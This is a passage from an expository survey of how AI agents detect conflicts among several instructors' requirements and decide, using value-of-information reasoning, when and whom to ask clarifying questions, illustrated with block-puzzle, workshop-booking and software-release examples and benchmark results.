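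Specifications from different viewpoints may contradict one another for some time. Finkelstein, Gabbay and colleagues (1994), in *Inconsistency handling in multiperspective specifications*, and Easterbrook, Finkelstein and colleagues (1994), in *Coordinating Conflicting ViewPoints by Managing Inconsistency*, treat inconsistency as something to manage, which can mean removing it or continuing to work while it remains. Nuseibeh, Easterbrook and Russo, in *Making Inconsistency Respectable in Software Development*, regard detecting and handling inconsistencies as an inevitable part of building software.

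An agent can likewise note the clash over rooms and still draft the workshop's agenda, which is the same in any room. But it must not book a room as if the conflict were resolved.

Work on viewpoints also stresses keeping a record of how people resolved each inconsistency, because a later change can undo the resolution. Suppose C gives up Friday so that everyone can use R1, but its price then rises to €550, which is over B's limit. Without the record, the agent might hold C to a concession that no longer helps anyone.

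Easterbrook distinguished conflicts over terminology, the interpretation of current requirements, and what the system should be like. Translating statements into a shared frame can resolve many conflicts of the first two kinds, but people who want different designs may still disagree even when they understand each other perfectly.

Some requirements clash only in particular circumstances. *Managing conflicts in goal-driven requirements engineering* (van Lamsweerde, Darimont and Letier, 1998) describes the inconsistencies that arise when analysts gather goals from several stakeholders. In one form, called *divergence*, people can normally satisfy all the goals together, but not under a certain *boundary condition*.

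*Goal-Conflict Detection based on Temporal Satisfiability Checking* (Degiovanni, Ricci and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a pump in a mine. One goal is to run the pump when the water is high, and another is to switch it off when there is methane. The controller can satisfy both goals unless high water and methane occur together.

Formally, let Dom be the known facts about the setting and G₁, …, Gₙ the goals. The goals diverge if there is a boundary condition BC that meets three requirements:

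- Dom, BC and all the goals cannot hold together.
- Dom, BC and the goals can hold together if any one goal is left out.
- BC does more than restate that the goals do not all hold.

The first two requirements mean that the goals form a minimal unsatisfiable set whenever BC holds. The agent can therefore use the same method to find whose goals clash, once it has identified the circumstances to test.

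An assistant preparing a release announcement might work for a marketer who wants it to go out at release and a lawyer who wants nothing to go out without approval. Both can have what they want if the lawyer approves the text in time, so the instructions conflict only if the release comes before the approval.

If the agent checked only for one acceptable outcome, it would miss this conflict. It would also accept the pump goals, because the water might never rise. When a rule will apply repeatedly or in the future, the agent should test it against the circumstances it can foresee.

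Degiovanni and colleagues' method finds candidate conditions automatically. It maps every way the goals can hold and derives the conditions from what lies outside that map. For the pump, it produced a broader condition than the one people would write first, but it still had to check that every goal was necessary to the conflict.

Instructors also need to understand a conflict once the agent has found it. *LEGOS-SLEEC* (2025) presents a tool that finds situational conflicts like this among social, legal and ethical rules. In a preliminary evaluation, stakeholders used two versions of its explanations. The newer version left out more than 80 percent of the facts about each situation as irrelevant, and every stakeholder understood and resolved the conflicts faster with it. For the mine pump, such an explanation would mention the water and the methane but not the other sensor readings.

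### How well language models detect conflicts

*Precision* and *recall* measure how well an agent detects genuine conflicts. Precision is the share of reported conflicts that are genuine, and when it is low, the agent bothers people about disagreements they don't have. Recall is the share of genuine conflicts that the agent reports. An agent that misses too many of them acts on requirements that cannot all be met.

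In one promising design, a language model does the translation and a solver does the final test. *A Short Survey on Formalising Software Requirements using Large Language Models* (2025) reports that SAT-LLM, a system of this kind, detected conflicting requirements with a precision of 1.00 (no false alarms) and a recall of 0.83 (it missed about one conflict in six), and did better than ChatGPT alone.

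Hall and Eiers' VERIMED divides the work the same way, but its main test set contained no conflicts. The solver confirmed that all 64 hemodialysis requirements could be satisfied together. In a further test, the researchers altered individual requirements, and the system detected the change in 249 of 256 cases. But it had the original version for comparison, which an agent acting for several instructors would not have.

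VERIMED also shows how easily translation can change the role of a statement. One requirement sets off an alarm when pressure in the patient's venous line falls below a limit. Another requires the pressure to stay at least 22.5 mmHg above that limit. The solver treated the second requirement as always true and flagged the alarm as redundant. But if keeping the pressure up is an aim that the machine might miss, the alarm is there for that case. Hall and Eiers advise engineers to inspect such flags before acting on them.

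Models that judge conflicts without a solver have produced very uneven results. *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (2025) gave models 380 sets of contradictory statements about where objects lay on an imaginary map. The models could answer with an inferred relation between two objects or point out that the statements were inconsistent.

| Model | Contradictory sets recognized |
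|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 58% |
| o1-mini | 91% |
| o4-mini | 99% |

This test is similar to the block puzzle because the models had to combine several spatial statements. The models trained to reason at length did much better than GPT-4o. But every set contained a contradiction, so the figures measure only recall, and a program that always answered "inconsistent" would have scored 100 percent.

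*ConInstruct* (2025) tests whether models notice conflicting constraints within one instruction. GPT-4o scored 88.3 out of 100 when the two constraints were of the same type and 78.3 when they were of different types. Guessing would score about 50. The room wishes are of different types (size, price and date), which is the harder case, and there are three of them instead of two.

Models can also report a contradiction between statements that could all be true. *Phantom Paradoxes* (2026) found this error in four open models, and it was more common when the truth of the statements depended on one another in a circle. Instructors sometimes make such circular statements, as when A will come if B comes and B will come if A comes. These are consistent, since both can come or both can stay away. The study did not test invitations, however.

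False alarms were also common in *Two Truths and A Lie?* (2026), which had a model check requirements for many kinds of quality problems. The model's median precision was 0.48, so slightly more than half of its warnings were wrong. Its median accuracy was higher, at 0.74, because it gave no warning for most of the requirements that had no problem. These figures cover all the quality problems, not just conflicts, but people would soon ignore an agent if that share of its interruptions were false alarms.

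Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu (2026) report much higher scores in *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy*. They gave four models 30 business scenarios and asked which types of ambiguity each scenario contained. All four models, including Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.1, identified contradictions with precision and recall between 0.955 and 1.00.

The task was easier than those numbers suggest. Every scenario contained three of four possible types, and each model had to name exactly three, so random guessing would score 0.75 overall. The models also had definitions and worked examples of each type.

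A model also did not have to show that a contradiction was real. In one scenario, a company's constitution bans features that create psychological dependency, while an investor wants as many users as possible to return daily. A product might bring people back without making them dependent. To find out whether the two demands really conflict, the agent would have to check the company's actual options against both.

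Finding more conflicts isn't necessarily an improvement. *QUARE* (2026) describes a system in which instances of one model negotiate requirements from different perspectives. The system reported 3.2 times as many conflicts as a rival system, resolved 25 percent of them and left the rest for people to review. Leaving those to people is sensible, but the higher count could include more false alarms as well as more real conflicts.

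He et al. tested whether models could both notice and locate contradictions. They gave models sets of about 30 factual claims and asked for the largest group that could all be true together. A model either chose the group in a single step or judged whether smaller groups were consistent while the QuickXplain algorithm narrowed down each contradiction. The table shows the share of sound claims that the models kept, for sets from two fact-checking collections.

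| Model | VitaminC, single step | VitaminC, with search | FEVER, single step | FEVER, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62% | 96% | 90% | 95% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 57% | 97% | 98% | 96% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 73% | 99% | 82% | 98% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93% | 100% | 98% | 98% |

Models working in a single step often noticed that something was wrong but threw out far too much. An agent that did the same might reopen the whole workshop plan because three wishes about the room clashed. The search helped most on VitaminC, where contradictions often depend on small factual details. But every contradiction there is between two claims, so those results don't show that the method would find a three-way conflict like the one over rooms.

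An agent can use the search without the deletion that follows it. He et al. warn that consistency is not the same as truth, and that automatic removal can suppress a valid minority claim. With several instructors, automatic removal could also silently drop one person's requirement.

### Keeping track of who believes what

All of this depends on an accurate record of who has said and accepted what. Zhu and colleagues tested how well language models could infer that from the puzzle recordings. They compared the models with a method that applies three fixed rules:

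- *Seeing is believing*: what people can see updates what they believe.
- *Acting is believing*: what people do reveals what they intend.
- *Saying is believing*: what people say expresses what they believe.

The method used the annotated recordings and human labels for whether each person accepted, doubted or denied a statement. Once at least two people accepted the same relation between blocks, the method added it to their common ground. If someone doubted the relation, the method removed that person from the group sharing the belief, and if someone denied it, the method removed the shared belief altogether.

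The researchers measured overlap with the Dice score. For two sets X and Y, the score is 2|X ∩ Y| / (|X| + |Y|), which ranges from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical sets. If a model lists four shared beliefs, the rules list six, and two appear on both lists, the score is 4/10, or 0.4. A "turn" here runs from one change in the common ground to the next, so several people can speak in one turn.

The following averages cover the nine groups that completed the puzzle successfully.

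| Comparison | Dice score per turn | Dice score per dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B's beliefs and the rules' beliefs | 0.140 | 0.221 |
| Qwen3 4B's beliefs and the rules' beliefs | 0.115 | 0.138 |
| GPT-5-mini or GPT-5's beliefs and the rules' beliefs | 0.288 | 0.363 |
| The rules' beliefs and the actual structure | 0.062 | 0.369 |

The low scores in the first three rows show that the models usually inferred different shared beliefs from those the rules produced. The models weren't necessarily wrong, because the rules were unreliable too. The last row shows that the structure implied by the rule-based beliefs had little in common with the actual structure on the table, especially when the two were compared turn by turn.

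The structure is an imperfect standard too. Zhu and colleagues treat it as the observable result of what the group has accepted, but when a builder puts down the wrong orange block, Director 2 may reject it even though everyone can see it there. An agent should record where each person believes a block is separately from whether they believe it belongs there.

When the researchers asked Qwen to reconstruct the structure from all the annotations, it scored 0.668 per dialogue, well above the rules' 0.369. Yet it agreed with the rules about shared beliefs less than either of the other models did. A model can apparently follow what a group is building without agreeing with the rules about who accepts it. Llama and Qwen were very small models, and all the models tested are older than those in use at the end of 2026.

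Group 7, which never built a correct structure, produced the opposite result. Qwen and GPT matched the rules perfectly, scoring 1.000 both per turn and per dialogue. Zhu and colleagues explain that the group was so confused that it had little common ground to find, and the models returned small or even empty sets. The perfect scores suggest that a model can sometimes detect when a group has agreed on almost nothing, but they don't show that it can follow a complicated set of beliefs. When a group has agreed on so little, a builder has good reason to check before relying on anyone's apparent consent.

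## When is a question worth asking?

An agent that finds a gap or conflict in its instructions must decide whether resolving it is worth anyone's time. Decision theory has a standard rule for this, which goes back to Ronald Howard's 1966 work on the value of information. A question is worth asking if the agent expects that knowing the answer will prevent more loss than asking causes.

### From the general formula to a simple one

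Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply the rule to agents built on language models. The agent begins with a belief *b*, which gives a probability b(θ) to each thing, θ, that the user might want. U(θ, a) measures how good action *a* would be if the user wanted θ. If the agent acts now, the best it can expect is:

V(b) = max over *a* of Σ b(θ) × U(θ, a)

A question *q* may receive any of several answers *y*. Each answer would change the agent's belief to some new belief b_y, and the agent would then choose the best action for that belief. The value of the question is the average result after asking, minus the result of acting now:

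VoI(q) = Σ p(y | q) × V(b_y) − V(b)

If each question costs *c*, the agent picks the question with the highest VoI(q) − c. It acts when no question scores above zero.

A question's value comes entirely from the chance that the answer will change what the agent does. Asking Director 1 whether the orange block is small therefore has no value, however serious a mistake would be, because the answer would be yes either way.

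Lecture notes for the University of Illinois' *ECE 307*, a course on engineering decisions, call an expert's information perfect if it is always correct. For the builder, an answer must also settle which move is right, as Director 2's answer about the length would. The formula then becomes much simpler. Without the answer, the agent takes the action it thinks best, which is wrong with probability *p*, and a mistake costs *L*. With the answer, it avoids the mistake. The value of the question is therefore p × L, and the agent should ask when:

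p × L > c

### The orange block, counted in turns

Suppose the builder has heard only Director 1 and thinks it 40 percent likely that the orange block is large. Asking Director 2 takes one turn. If the builder wrongly places a small block and someone catches the mistake at once, removing it and placing a large one takes two extra turns. The expected loss from not asking is 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 turns, which is less than the one turn needed to ask, so the builder should place the small block without asking.

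If nobody notices the mistake until the builder has stacked two more blocks on top, the repair takes six extra turns, because the builder has to remove all three blocks and then place three again. The expected loss is now 0.4 × 6 = 2.4 turns, so the builder should ask before placing the first block.

| Blocks on top when someone notices | Extra turns | Expected loss | Ask if the chance of a mistake is above |
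|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 0.8 turns | 50% |
| One | 4 | 1.6 turns | 25% |
| Two | 6 | 2.4 turns | 17% |

The first row helps explain why builders in the Minecraft recordings so often placed a block and then checked it. With only two possibilities, a builder who picks the more likely one is wrong at most half the time. If a repair takes two turns and a question takes one, asking first never saves turns on average.

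Guessing is riskier in the three-director puzzle, because only Director 2 could object. Let *r* be the chance that Director 2 objects at once, and suppose that otherwise the mistake is discovered two blocks later. The expected loss is 0.4 × (6 − 4r) turns, which is below one turn only if *r* is above 87.5 percent. Unless the builder is that confident that Director 2 will object at once, placing the block without asking is premature.

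### An answer loses value as work builds up

The builder can avoid the six turns only by asking in time. Once two blocks are on top of the wrong one, Director 2's answer can only keep the repair from getting longer.

*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in longer tasks. The researchers removed a piece of information from the instructions, prevented the agent from asking questions, and supplied the information at a chosen point in the work. The table shows the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeded on a set of tool-using tasks. "Goal" means the instructions left out what the agent should produce, and "input" means they left out which data to use.

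| When the agent received the information | Goal | Input |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| After 10% of the work | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| After 30% | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| After 50% | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| After 70% | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| After 90% | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| Never | 0.40 | 0.33 |

Nearly everything an agent does depends on its goal, so a wrong guess about the goal quickly spoils the work. Fewer steps depend on a particular input, and the agent can sometimes find the right data by searching. Some of these averages rest on only a handful of tasks. A late answer can still help. In code repair, providing a missing rule after 90 percent of the work was done still raised success from 0.56 to 0.68.

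Gulati and colleagues let three models ask questions freely in 100 sessions each, and the models' timing was poor. GPT-5.2 asked in 52 percent of sessions, and its first question came on average 43 percent of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23 percent, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

### Estimating the value before asking

In the puzzle example, the probability and the costs were given, but a working agent has to estimate them. Three systems from 2026 estimate them in different ways. Researchers tested each with a single simulated user, so none had to choose whom to ask.

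REVOIR, which Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, presented in September, carries out the calculation while it is talking to the user. On ambiguous factual questions, it works as follows:

1. A language model proposes five guesses at what the user means and scores how well each fits the conversation.
2. The model drafts five possible questions.
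3. For each question, it simulates the reply that the user would give under each guess, updates the scores, and estimates how good its final answer would then be.
4. It asks the best question if the result, minus the cost of reading and replying, beats the value of answering immediately.

The calculation also allows for users who correct a wrong answer without being asked. When these corrections take little effort, acting first becomes more attractive.

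One of the rival methods, REIGN, is the same system except that it chooses questions that most reduce its uncertainty about the user's meaning, whether or not this would improve the answer. ReAct prompts a model to reason and then either ask or answer, without calculating anything. The following results are for Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, when its first answer was final. Scores run from 0 to 1.

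| Method | Questions per conversation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 0 | 0.495 |
| REVOIR, smallest word allowance | 1.9 | 0.537 |
| ReAct | 3.8 | 0.541 |
| REVOIR, largest word allowance | 5.6 | 0.553 |
| REIGN, largest word allowance | 9.1 | 0.536 |
| Best of 20 ReAct attempts | 5.6 | 0.564 |
| ReAct, shown the correct answer | 0 | 0.619 |

REVOIR's main advantage here is that it needs fewer questions and less computing. At its smallest allowance, it nearly matched ReAct while asking half as many questions. Running 20 ReAct attempts gave a slightly better result but took more than three times as much computing as REVOIR at its largest allowance. When users could correct answers, REVOIR at that allowance cut its questions from 5.6 to 2.6 and relied on 1.3 corrections. The other methods did not similarly reduce their combined number of questions and corrections.

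The gains were larger in a simulated kitchen, where the agent had to prepare meals for people with unstated preferences, such as for non-dairy milk. REVOIR satisfied 56 percent of new users' preferences when it had examples of other users' preferences to draw on. A model trained specifically to ask about preferences satisfied about 44 percent and asked roughly five times as many questions. Even an agent that always asked did about six percentage points worse than REVOIR.

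With one newer model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, direct answers did better than every method that asked questions. The model wrote long replies that covered several meanings of a question, for example by listing everyone who had played Santa in different versions of a film, and the scoring did not penalize the extra material. A builder cannot cover several meanings this way, because only one block fits in each position.

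Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also found that GPT-5.4-mini, prompted with ReAct, asked very few questions once its reasoning effort rose above the low setting. But Madge and colleagues had found that Llama 2 asked more questions when told to think step by step. More reasoning evidently does not affect every model in the same way, so developers cannot rely on it to decide when an agent should ask.

### Training a model to ask useful questions

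CIGAsk, which Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, introduced in the same month, moves the calculation into training. The researchers already know the correct answer to each training problem, so they can measure how much a user's reply helped. They take a fixed copy of the model and compare the probability it gives to the correct answer with and without the reply:

Counterfactual information gain = log P(correct answer | conversation with the reply) − log P(correct answer | conversation without it)

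If the reply raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.8, the gain is log 4, or about 1.39. If the probability doesn't change, the gain is zero. "Which period are you asking about?" scores higher on this measure than "Could you provide more context?" In one test problem, a company's accounts listed figures for two years. Asking for more context led only to a restatement of the request and a wrong answer, but asking about the period led to the right year and figure.

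The model learns what to ask from this reward and when to ask from a second one, which uses labels that mark each training problem as ambiguous or clear. The model gains 0.3 for asking about an ambiguous problem and loses 0.3 for failing to ask. On a clear problem, it loses 0.3 for asking and gets 0 for answering directly.

Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B this way and tested it on 1,952 questions about financial tables and text. The score below is F1, which here measures the word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one.

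| Method | Score | Asked when ambiguous | Asked when clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 0.312 | 0% | 0% |
| Always ask first | 0.177 | 100% | 100% |
| ReAct | 0.481 | 33% | 41% |
| Training on example conversations only | 0.581 | 0% | 0% |
| CIGAsk | 0.795 | 87% | 26% |
| CIGAsk without the reward for when to ask | 0.736 | 17% | 4% |
| CIGAsk without information gain | 0.744 | 76% | 17% |

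Both rewards helped, and so did using a fixed copy of the model to score the questions. The result fell to 0.607 when the model scored its own questions as it changed during training. When Li and colleagues trained the same model that a rival method, SGP, had used, CIGAsk scored 0.774 against SGP's reported 0.726, although the two tests followed different procedures.

CIGAsk still asked many needless questions. It asked questions on 26 percent of the clear problems, and only 16 percent of the problems in this collection are ambiguous. By these figures, about six in ten of the problems it asked about were already clear. The version trained on SGP's model asked questions on only 3 percent of the clear problems.

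The rewards also don't account for how serious a mistake would be. On its own, the reward for when to ask favors asking whenever the problem is more than one-third likely to be ambiguous, whether a mistake would take two turns to repair or six. A developer who wanted CIGAsk to follow p × L > c would have to vary the penalties with the severity of a mistake.

### Which missing facts mattered most in software work

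Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) measured which missing information most harms a coding agent's performance, then trained a model to ask about it. They removed some information from bug reports and change requests and had the agent attempt the work. Across 700 altered reports, its success rate fell from 43.8 to 23.7 percent.

They used Shapley values to estimate how important each kind of information is. This method credits each kind with its average contribution to predicted success, taking into account which other kinds are present. They then included the resulting weights in the reward for CLARITI, an 8-billion-parameter model that asks questions. The table compares the weights with the questions that CLARITI and GPT-5 asked.

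| Missing information | Weight | GPT-5's questions | CLARITI's questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| What exactly goes wrong, such as an error message | 0.340 | 10.2% | 26.4% |
| How to implement the change | 0.184 | 16.4% | 12.3% |
| Software versions and settings | 0.163 | 19.5% | 16.1% |
| How to reproduce the fault | 0.143 | 30.2% | 19.6% |
| What should happen instead | 0.105 | 21.5% | 16.7% |
| Outside documents | 0.065 | 2.2% | 5.5% |

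The uncertainty ranges overlap, so the ranking is only indicative. But how often a detail was missing didn't reliably show how much it mattered. Version details ranked third, though they were missing from only 3 percent of the badly specified reports that experts had examined. Error messages may help so much because they often point to the faulty part of the program.

In the other three parts of the reward, CLARITI lost credit for asking about something already in the report, asking generic or repetitive questions, and asking questions the user could not answer. A question counted as answerable if the original, complete report contained the answer. For example, a user could answer "Which Python version?" but not "What is the middleware execution order?"

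The coding agent solved 22.4 percent of 250 altered reports without clarification and 41.6 percent when given the complete versions. It solved 36.8 percent with answers to CLARITI's questions and 35.6 percent with answers to GPT-5's, a difference of three reports, so the two sets of questions were about equally useful. But CLARITI asked an average of 3.0 questions per report, compared with 5.1 for GPT-5.

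Only about 37 percent of either model's questions were answerable, so a question's value also depends on the probability *a* of getting an answer. That value is *a* × *p* × *L*. In the six-turn version of the orange block example, the builder should ask only if the chance of a useful answer is above 42 percent.

Vijayvargiya and colleagues argue that unanswerable questions do harm by filling the agent's context with useless material. When they trained CLARITI without the reward for answerability, its success rate dropped to 24.4 percent. But the share of answerable questions fell only from 37 to 34 percent. GPT-5 Nano had the same share and reached 29.6 percent, so something else about that training run probably contributed to the drop.

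### When the estimates are wrong

The rule is only as reliable as the estimates it uses. A model's probabilities are *calibrated* if events it gives a 40 percent chance happen about 40 percent of the time. Dong and colleagues found that their models were reasonably calibrated when guessing animals but less so when diagnosing diseases. The study treated a correct diagnosis as worth ten times as much as a correct animal guess, so the estimates were worse where mistakes mattered more.

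However, an agent only needs to know whether the probability of a mistake is above or below c/L, not its exact value. If a wrong orange block would waste six turns, the builder should ask at either a 25 or a 60 percent chance of a mistake. Putting the chance at 5 percent when it is really 40 would be a serious error, because the builder would act without asking and lose 2.4 turns on average to save the one turn a question takes.

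Estimation errors can also make an agent ask too many questions. In Dong and colleagues' guessing tasks, their agent with Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 5.01 when the penalty per question was 0.05, compared with 3.65 for the best alternative. At a penalty of 0.10, it scored 1.38, while a simple confidence threshold scored 2.28. At 0.20, it scored −0.96, below the zero it would have scored by asking nothing. With accurate estimates, the rule should not do worse on average than asking nothing, so the agent must have overrated its questions.

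Possibilities that the agent never considered are harder to handle. If the builder's list contains only short orange blocks, the builder gives a long block a probability of zero. p × L is then zero however high the stakes, so a question about long blocks never seems worth asking. REVOIR weighs only five guesses at a time, and Dong and colleagues used fixed lists of actions and questions. CLARITI was weaker than GPT-5 at noticing gaps that only a deep understanding of the code would reveal.

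An agent can guard against this by reserving some probability for "none of the above" and asking an open question when the stakes are high. In the six-turn case, reserving 17 percent would be enough to justify asking. But an agent that reserved that much for every block would never stop asking, so developers need to base the reserve on how often the agent's lists have been incomplete.

### The cost of asking too much

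Most of these calculations penalize every question equally or by its word count, but people find some questions much more annoying than others. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) gives each question a penalty of one unit, then adds up to one unit if it is hard to read and up to one more if it is not worth asking. A language model rates each question from 0 to 20 for readability and from 0 to 10 for value. A question that scores 15 and 4 would have a penalty of 1 + 0.25 + 0.6 = 1.85 units. Asking customers to confirm their only order would score poorly on value, because the agent can look up the order.

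When people compared conversations with the same number of questions, their judgments of which took more effort matched this measure 75 percent of the time, excluding ties.

Zhang and colleagues then tested eight models in customer service, again with simulated users. Without a limit, the agents asked 2.84 questions per session. Limits of one to three questions reduced the demand on users' attention by 36 to 73 percent and kept 86 to 94 percent of the task reward. A further check, which compared each proposed question with the user's earlier answers, reduced that demand by another 13 percent with little loss of reward. An agent with several instructors could use such a check to avoid asking one instructor something another has already told it.

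A method based on value of information did less well in this test. It earned slightly less reward than unrestricted asking (47.4 against 49.4 out of 100) and had a slightly higher attention cost (30.7 against 29.5). A simple limit on questions reduced the attention cost to 13.7, with a reward of 44.7. However, the value-of-information method estimated how much a question would reveal about the user's needs, not how much it would improve the result. Substituting the first for the second can lead to long conversations, as REIGN shows.

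People also have limited attention to divide among tasks. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) considers several tasks that share one person. If an agent searches for a fact on one task instead of asking, that person is free to help with another. In the study, an agent can also keep working while it waits for an answer, so the delay matters less. When an agent has several instructors, a question to the whole group takes attention from everyone who stops to read it.

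Questions can have a less obvious drawback, which *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found in an experiment with 180 people. Each participant used an assistant to make three everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock or an apartment. Half first answered two questions about their preferences. Two of the three recommendations broke a requirement the participant had been given, such as having the lock installed within a week.

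People who answered questions were more satisfied and felt better understood. But they spent less time checking the recommendations and more often accepted them unchanged, including the faulty ones. They were also more likely to accept a mistake in a part of the plan that a question had covered. For example, an assistant might ask whether someone wants to install a lock themselves, then recommend a plan that follows that preference but misses their deadline. The questions also made the recommendations more personal, so the experiment can't separate the effect of being asked from that of receiving a tailored answer.

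If directors react in the same way, a question could make them less likely to notice the builder's next mistake. The builder then couldn't count on someone catching a bad block at once, and the expected loss from later moves would rise.

### Questions that depend on one another

An agent that values each question separately can ask too many or too few. *Informational Substitutes* (2017) gives the example of a commuter deciding whether to take an umbrella. A barometer reading and a look at the sky are both useful, but each is probably worth less once the commuter has the other. Similarly, the builder could ask Director 2 how long the orange block is or which color fills the middle cell. In the six-turn case, if either answer would settle the matter, each question is worth 2.4 turns alone, but the two together are also worth 2.4. The agent can avoid asking a redundant question by recalculating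 the value of the remaining questions after every answer.

Questions that seem worthless separately are sometimes valuable together. Krause and Guestrin (2014), in *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models*, show that the value of information does not always shrink as observations accumulate, because an agent may need several of them before it has reason to change its action. When returns do diminish, picking the best observation one at a time achieves at least about 63 percent of the best possible result, but this guarantee does not hold when they don't.

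Suppose the agent arranging the workshop has a room that suits everyone. Another room would save €150, but it has only 30 seats and is free only on Thursday. The agent can switch if A accepts fewer seats and C accepts Thursday. It estimates that each is 50 percent likely, independently of the other. A wrong switch would cost €500. Each question takes €10 worth of someone's time.

If the agent asks only A and A agrees, there is still a 50 percent chance that C will refuse. Switching would then have an expected result of 0.5 × €150 − 0.5 × €500 = −€175, so the agent would keep the first room. Neither person's answer alone would change the agent's decision. But there is a 25 percent chance that both will agree, so the two answers together are worth 0.25 × €150 = €37.50. The agent should ask A first and ask C only if A agrees, at an average cost of €15. REVOIR and the agent built by Dong and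 colleagues look only one question ahead, so with these numbers they would ask neither person and keep the more expensive room.

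## Which instructor should get the question, and how should it be put?

The agent booking the workshop knew whom to ask, because A had asked for the seats and C for the Friday. Often, though, an agent knows what it needs to find out but not who can tell it. It then has to compare pairs of questions and instructors, because the same question can be valuable when one instructor answers it and worthless when another does.

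### One question, three directors

The value-of-information formula needs only a small change. If *i* is the person the agent asks, the chance of each answer *y* depends on *i*, and so does the cost:

Net value of (q, i) = Σ p(y | q, i) × V(b_y) − V(b) − c(q, i)

The agent now looks for the best pair instead of the best question.

In the six-turn version of the orange block example, the builder thinks there is a 40 percent chance that the block is long, and asking a question takes one turn. The builder wants to know how long the block is.

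| Addressee | Answer if the block is short | Answer if it is long | Value of the answer | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Director 1 | "It's small" | "It's small" | 0 turns | −1 turn |
| Director 2 | "It fills one cell" | "It fills two cells" | 2.4 turns | 1.4 turns |
| Director 3 | "I can't see it" | "I can't see it" | 0 turns | −1 turn |

An agent can rule out Directors 1 and 3 without any numbers, because neither would answer differently if the other possibility were true.

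Asking Director 2 can be worthwhile even if the answer is sometimes wrong. Suppose Director 2 is right with probability *r*, whichever block it is, and wrongly placing a long block also wastes six turns. A builder who follows the answer can expect to lose 6 × (1 − *r*) turns, so the answer is worth 2.4 − 6 × (1 − *r*) turns, or 1.8 turns if Director 2 is right 90 percent of the time. Asking takes one turn, so it is worthwhile only if Director 2 is right more than about 77 percent of the time.

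### Sources that are expensive, silent or wrong

Machine-learning researchers met the same problem in *active learning*, where a program chooses which examples a person should label. Early methods usually assumed a single person who always answered, was always right and always cost the same. Donmez and Carbonell (2008) dropped those assumptions in *Proactive Learning*. Their program chooses the example and the labeler together, allowing for labelers who decline to answer, make mistakes or charge different prices.

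When a labeler may not answer, the program multiplies the label's value by the chance of getting it, then subtracts the price. It doesn't know those chances at the start, so it spends part of its budget on trial questions about different kinds of examples. If a labeler answers one, the program raises its estimate of the chance that they will answer similar ones. A builder can learn about the directors in the same way. If Director 3 can't see one block on the left wall, they probably can't help with the blocks next to it either.

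It can be worth starting with someone who is less likely to know the answer if their time costs less. Suppose an answer is worth €40 to a project. A senior engineer always knows it, but asking takes €20 worth of their time. A junior engineer knows it half the time, says so when they don't, and costs €5 to ask. If the agent can ask only one of them, it should choose the senior engineer, for a net value of €20 rather than €15. But asking the junior engineer first, and the senior one only if necessary, is worth 0.5 × €40 + 0.5 × (€40 − €20) − €5 = €25, provided the delay costs nothing.

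This plan depends on the junior engineer saying "I don't know". If they guessed instead, the agent would have no reason to ask the senior engineer. An agent should therefore make it easy for people to say they don't know.

### Who knows, who owns the requirement and who bears the result

A label has a correct value that several people might know. In a joint project, one person often has the relevant knowledge while another has the authority to decide, and the result may affect someone else.

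Suppose the assistant preparing the software release has to choose when to switch the service off for the update. Three people could help, each for a different reason.

| Person | Reason to ask them | Suitable question | What the answer changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | Knows how the update works | How long will the service be down? | What the agent believes |
| Product manager | Owns the rule that the service stays up in office hours | May the outage run into office hours this once? | Which actions are allowed |
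| Head of customer support | Has staff who will take the complaints | Which hour would cause your staff the least trouble? | How good or bad each action is |

The engineer's approval of an outage at 10:00 doesn't lift the product manager's rule, and the product manager's guess that the update takes ten minutes is of little use to the agent. An agent that asks all three "Is Wednesday at 10:00 all right?" may get three approvals with different meanings: the update can run then, it is within the rule, and the support staff can cope.

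Asking the engineer first can save the others' time, because the agent may not need all three answers. If the engineer says the update takes ten minutes and can run at night, the office-hours rule no longer matters. If it takes twelve hours, the agent has to ask the product manager too.

The block puzzle hardly separates these reasons. Director 2 both knows how the far wall looks and has to approve it, and all three directors share in the result. The puzzle can therefore test whether a builder finds the person who knows, but not whether it can distinguish that person from the owner of a requirement.

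Sometimes the people affected are too numerous to ask, such as all the customers of a service. Krentsel and colleagues describe delegates who speak for users, including product managers, domain experts, and safety and compliance reviewers. Krentsel and colleagues expect these delegates to gather detailed feedback from users and to draw on policies, standards and experience. A delegate who has done neither is only giving a personal opinion, so the agent can reasonably ask what the answer is based on.

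To find the owner of a requirement, the agent needs a record of more than who typed it. Gotel and Finkelstein (1995), in *Contribution Structures*, proposed such a record for software teams' documents. They distinguished the person whose position a statement expresses, the person who worked out its content, and the person who wrote it down.

In the release example, the product manager might want the service up during office hours, an analyst might turn that into "no outage between 9:00 and 17:00", and a trainee might copy that wording into the team's task tracker. The tracker would show only the trainee's name. The agent should ask the analyst which time zone the hours refer to, and ask the product manager for any exception. The trainee can only confirm whether the copy is accurate.

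Such a record can also go out of date. If the product manager leaves the company, the tracker still lists the rule, but the person it names can no longer grant an exception. The agent then has to ask who is now responsible for the rule before it asks anything about the rule.

### Finding the right colleague

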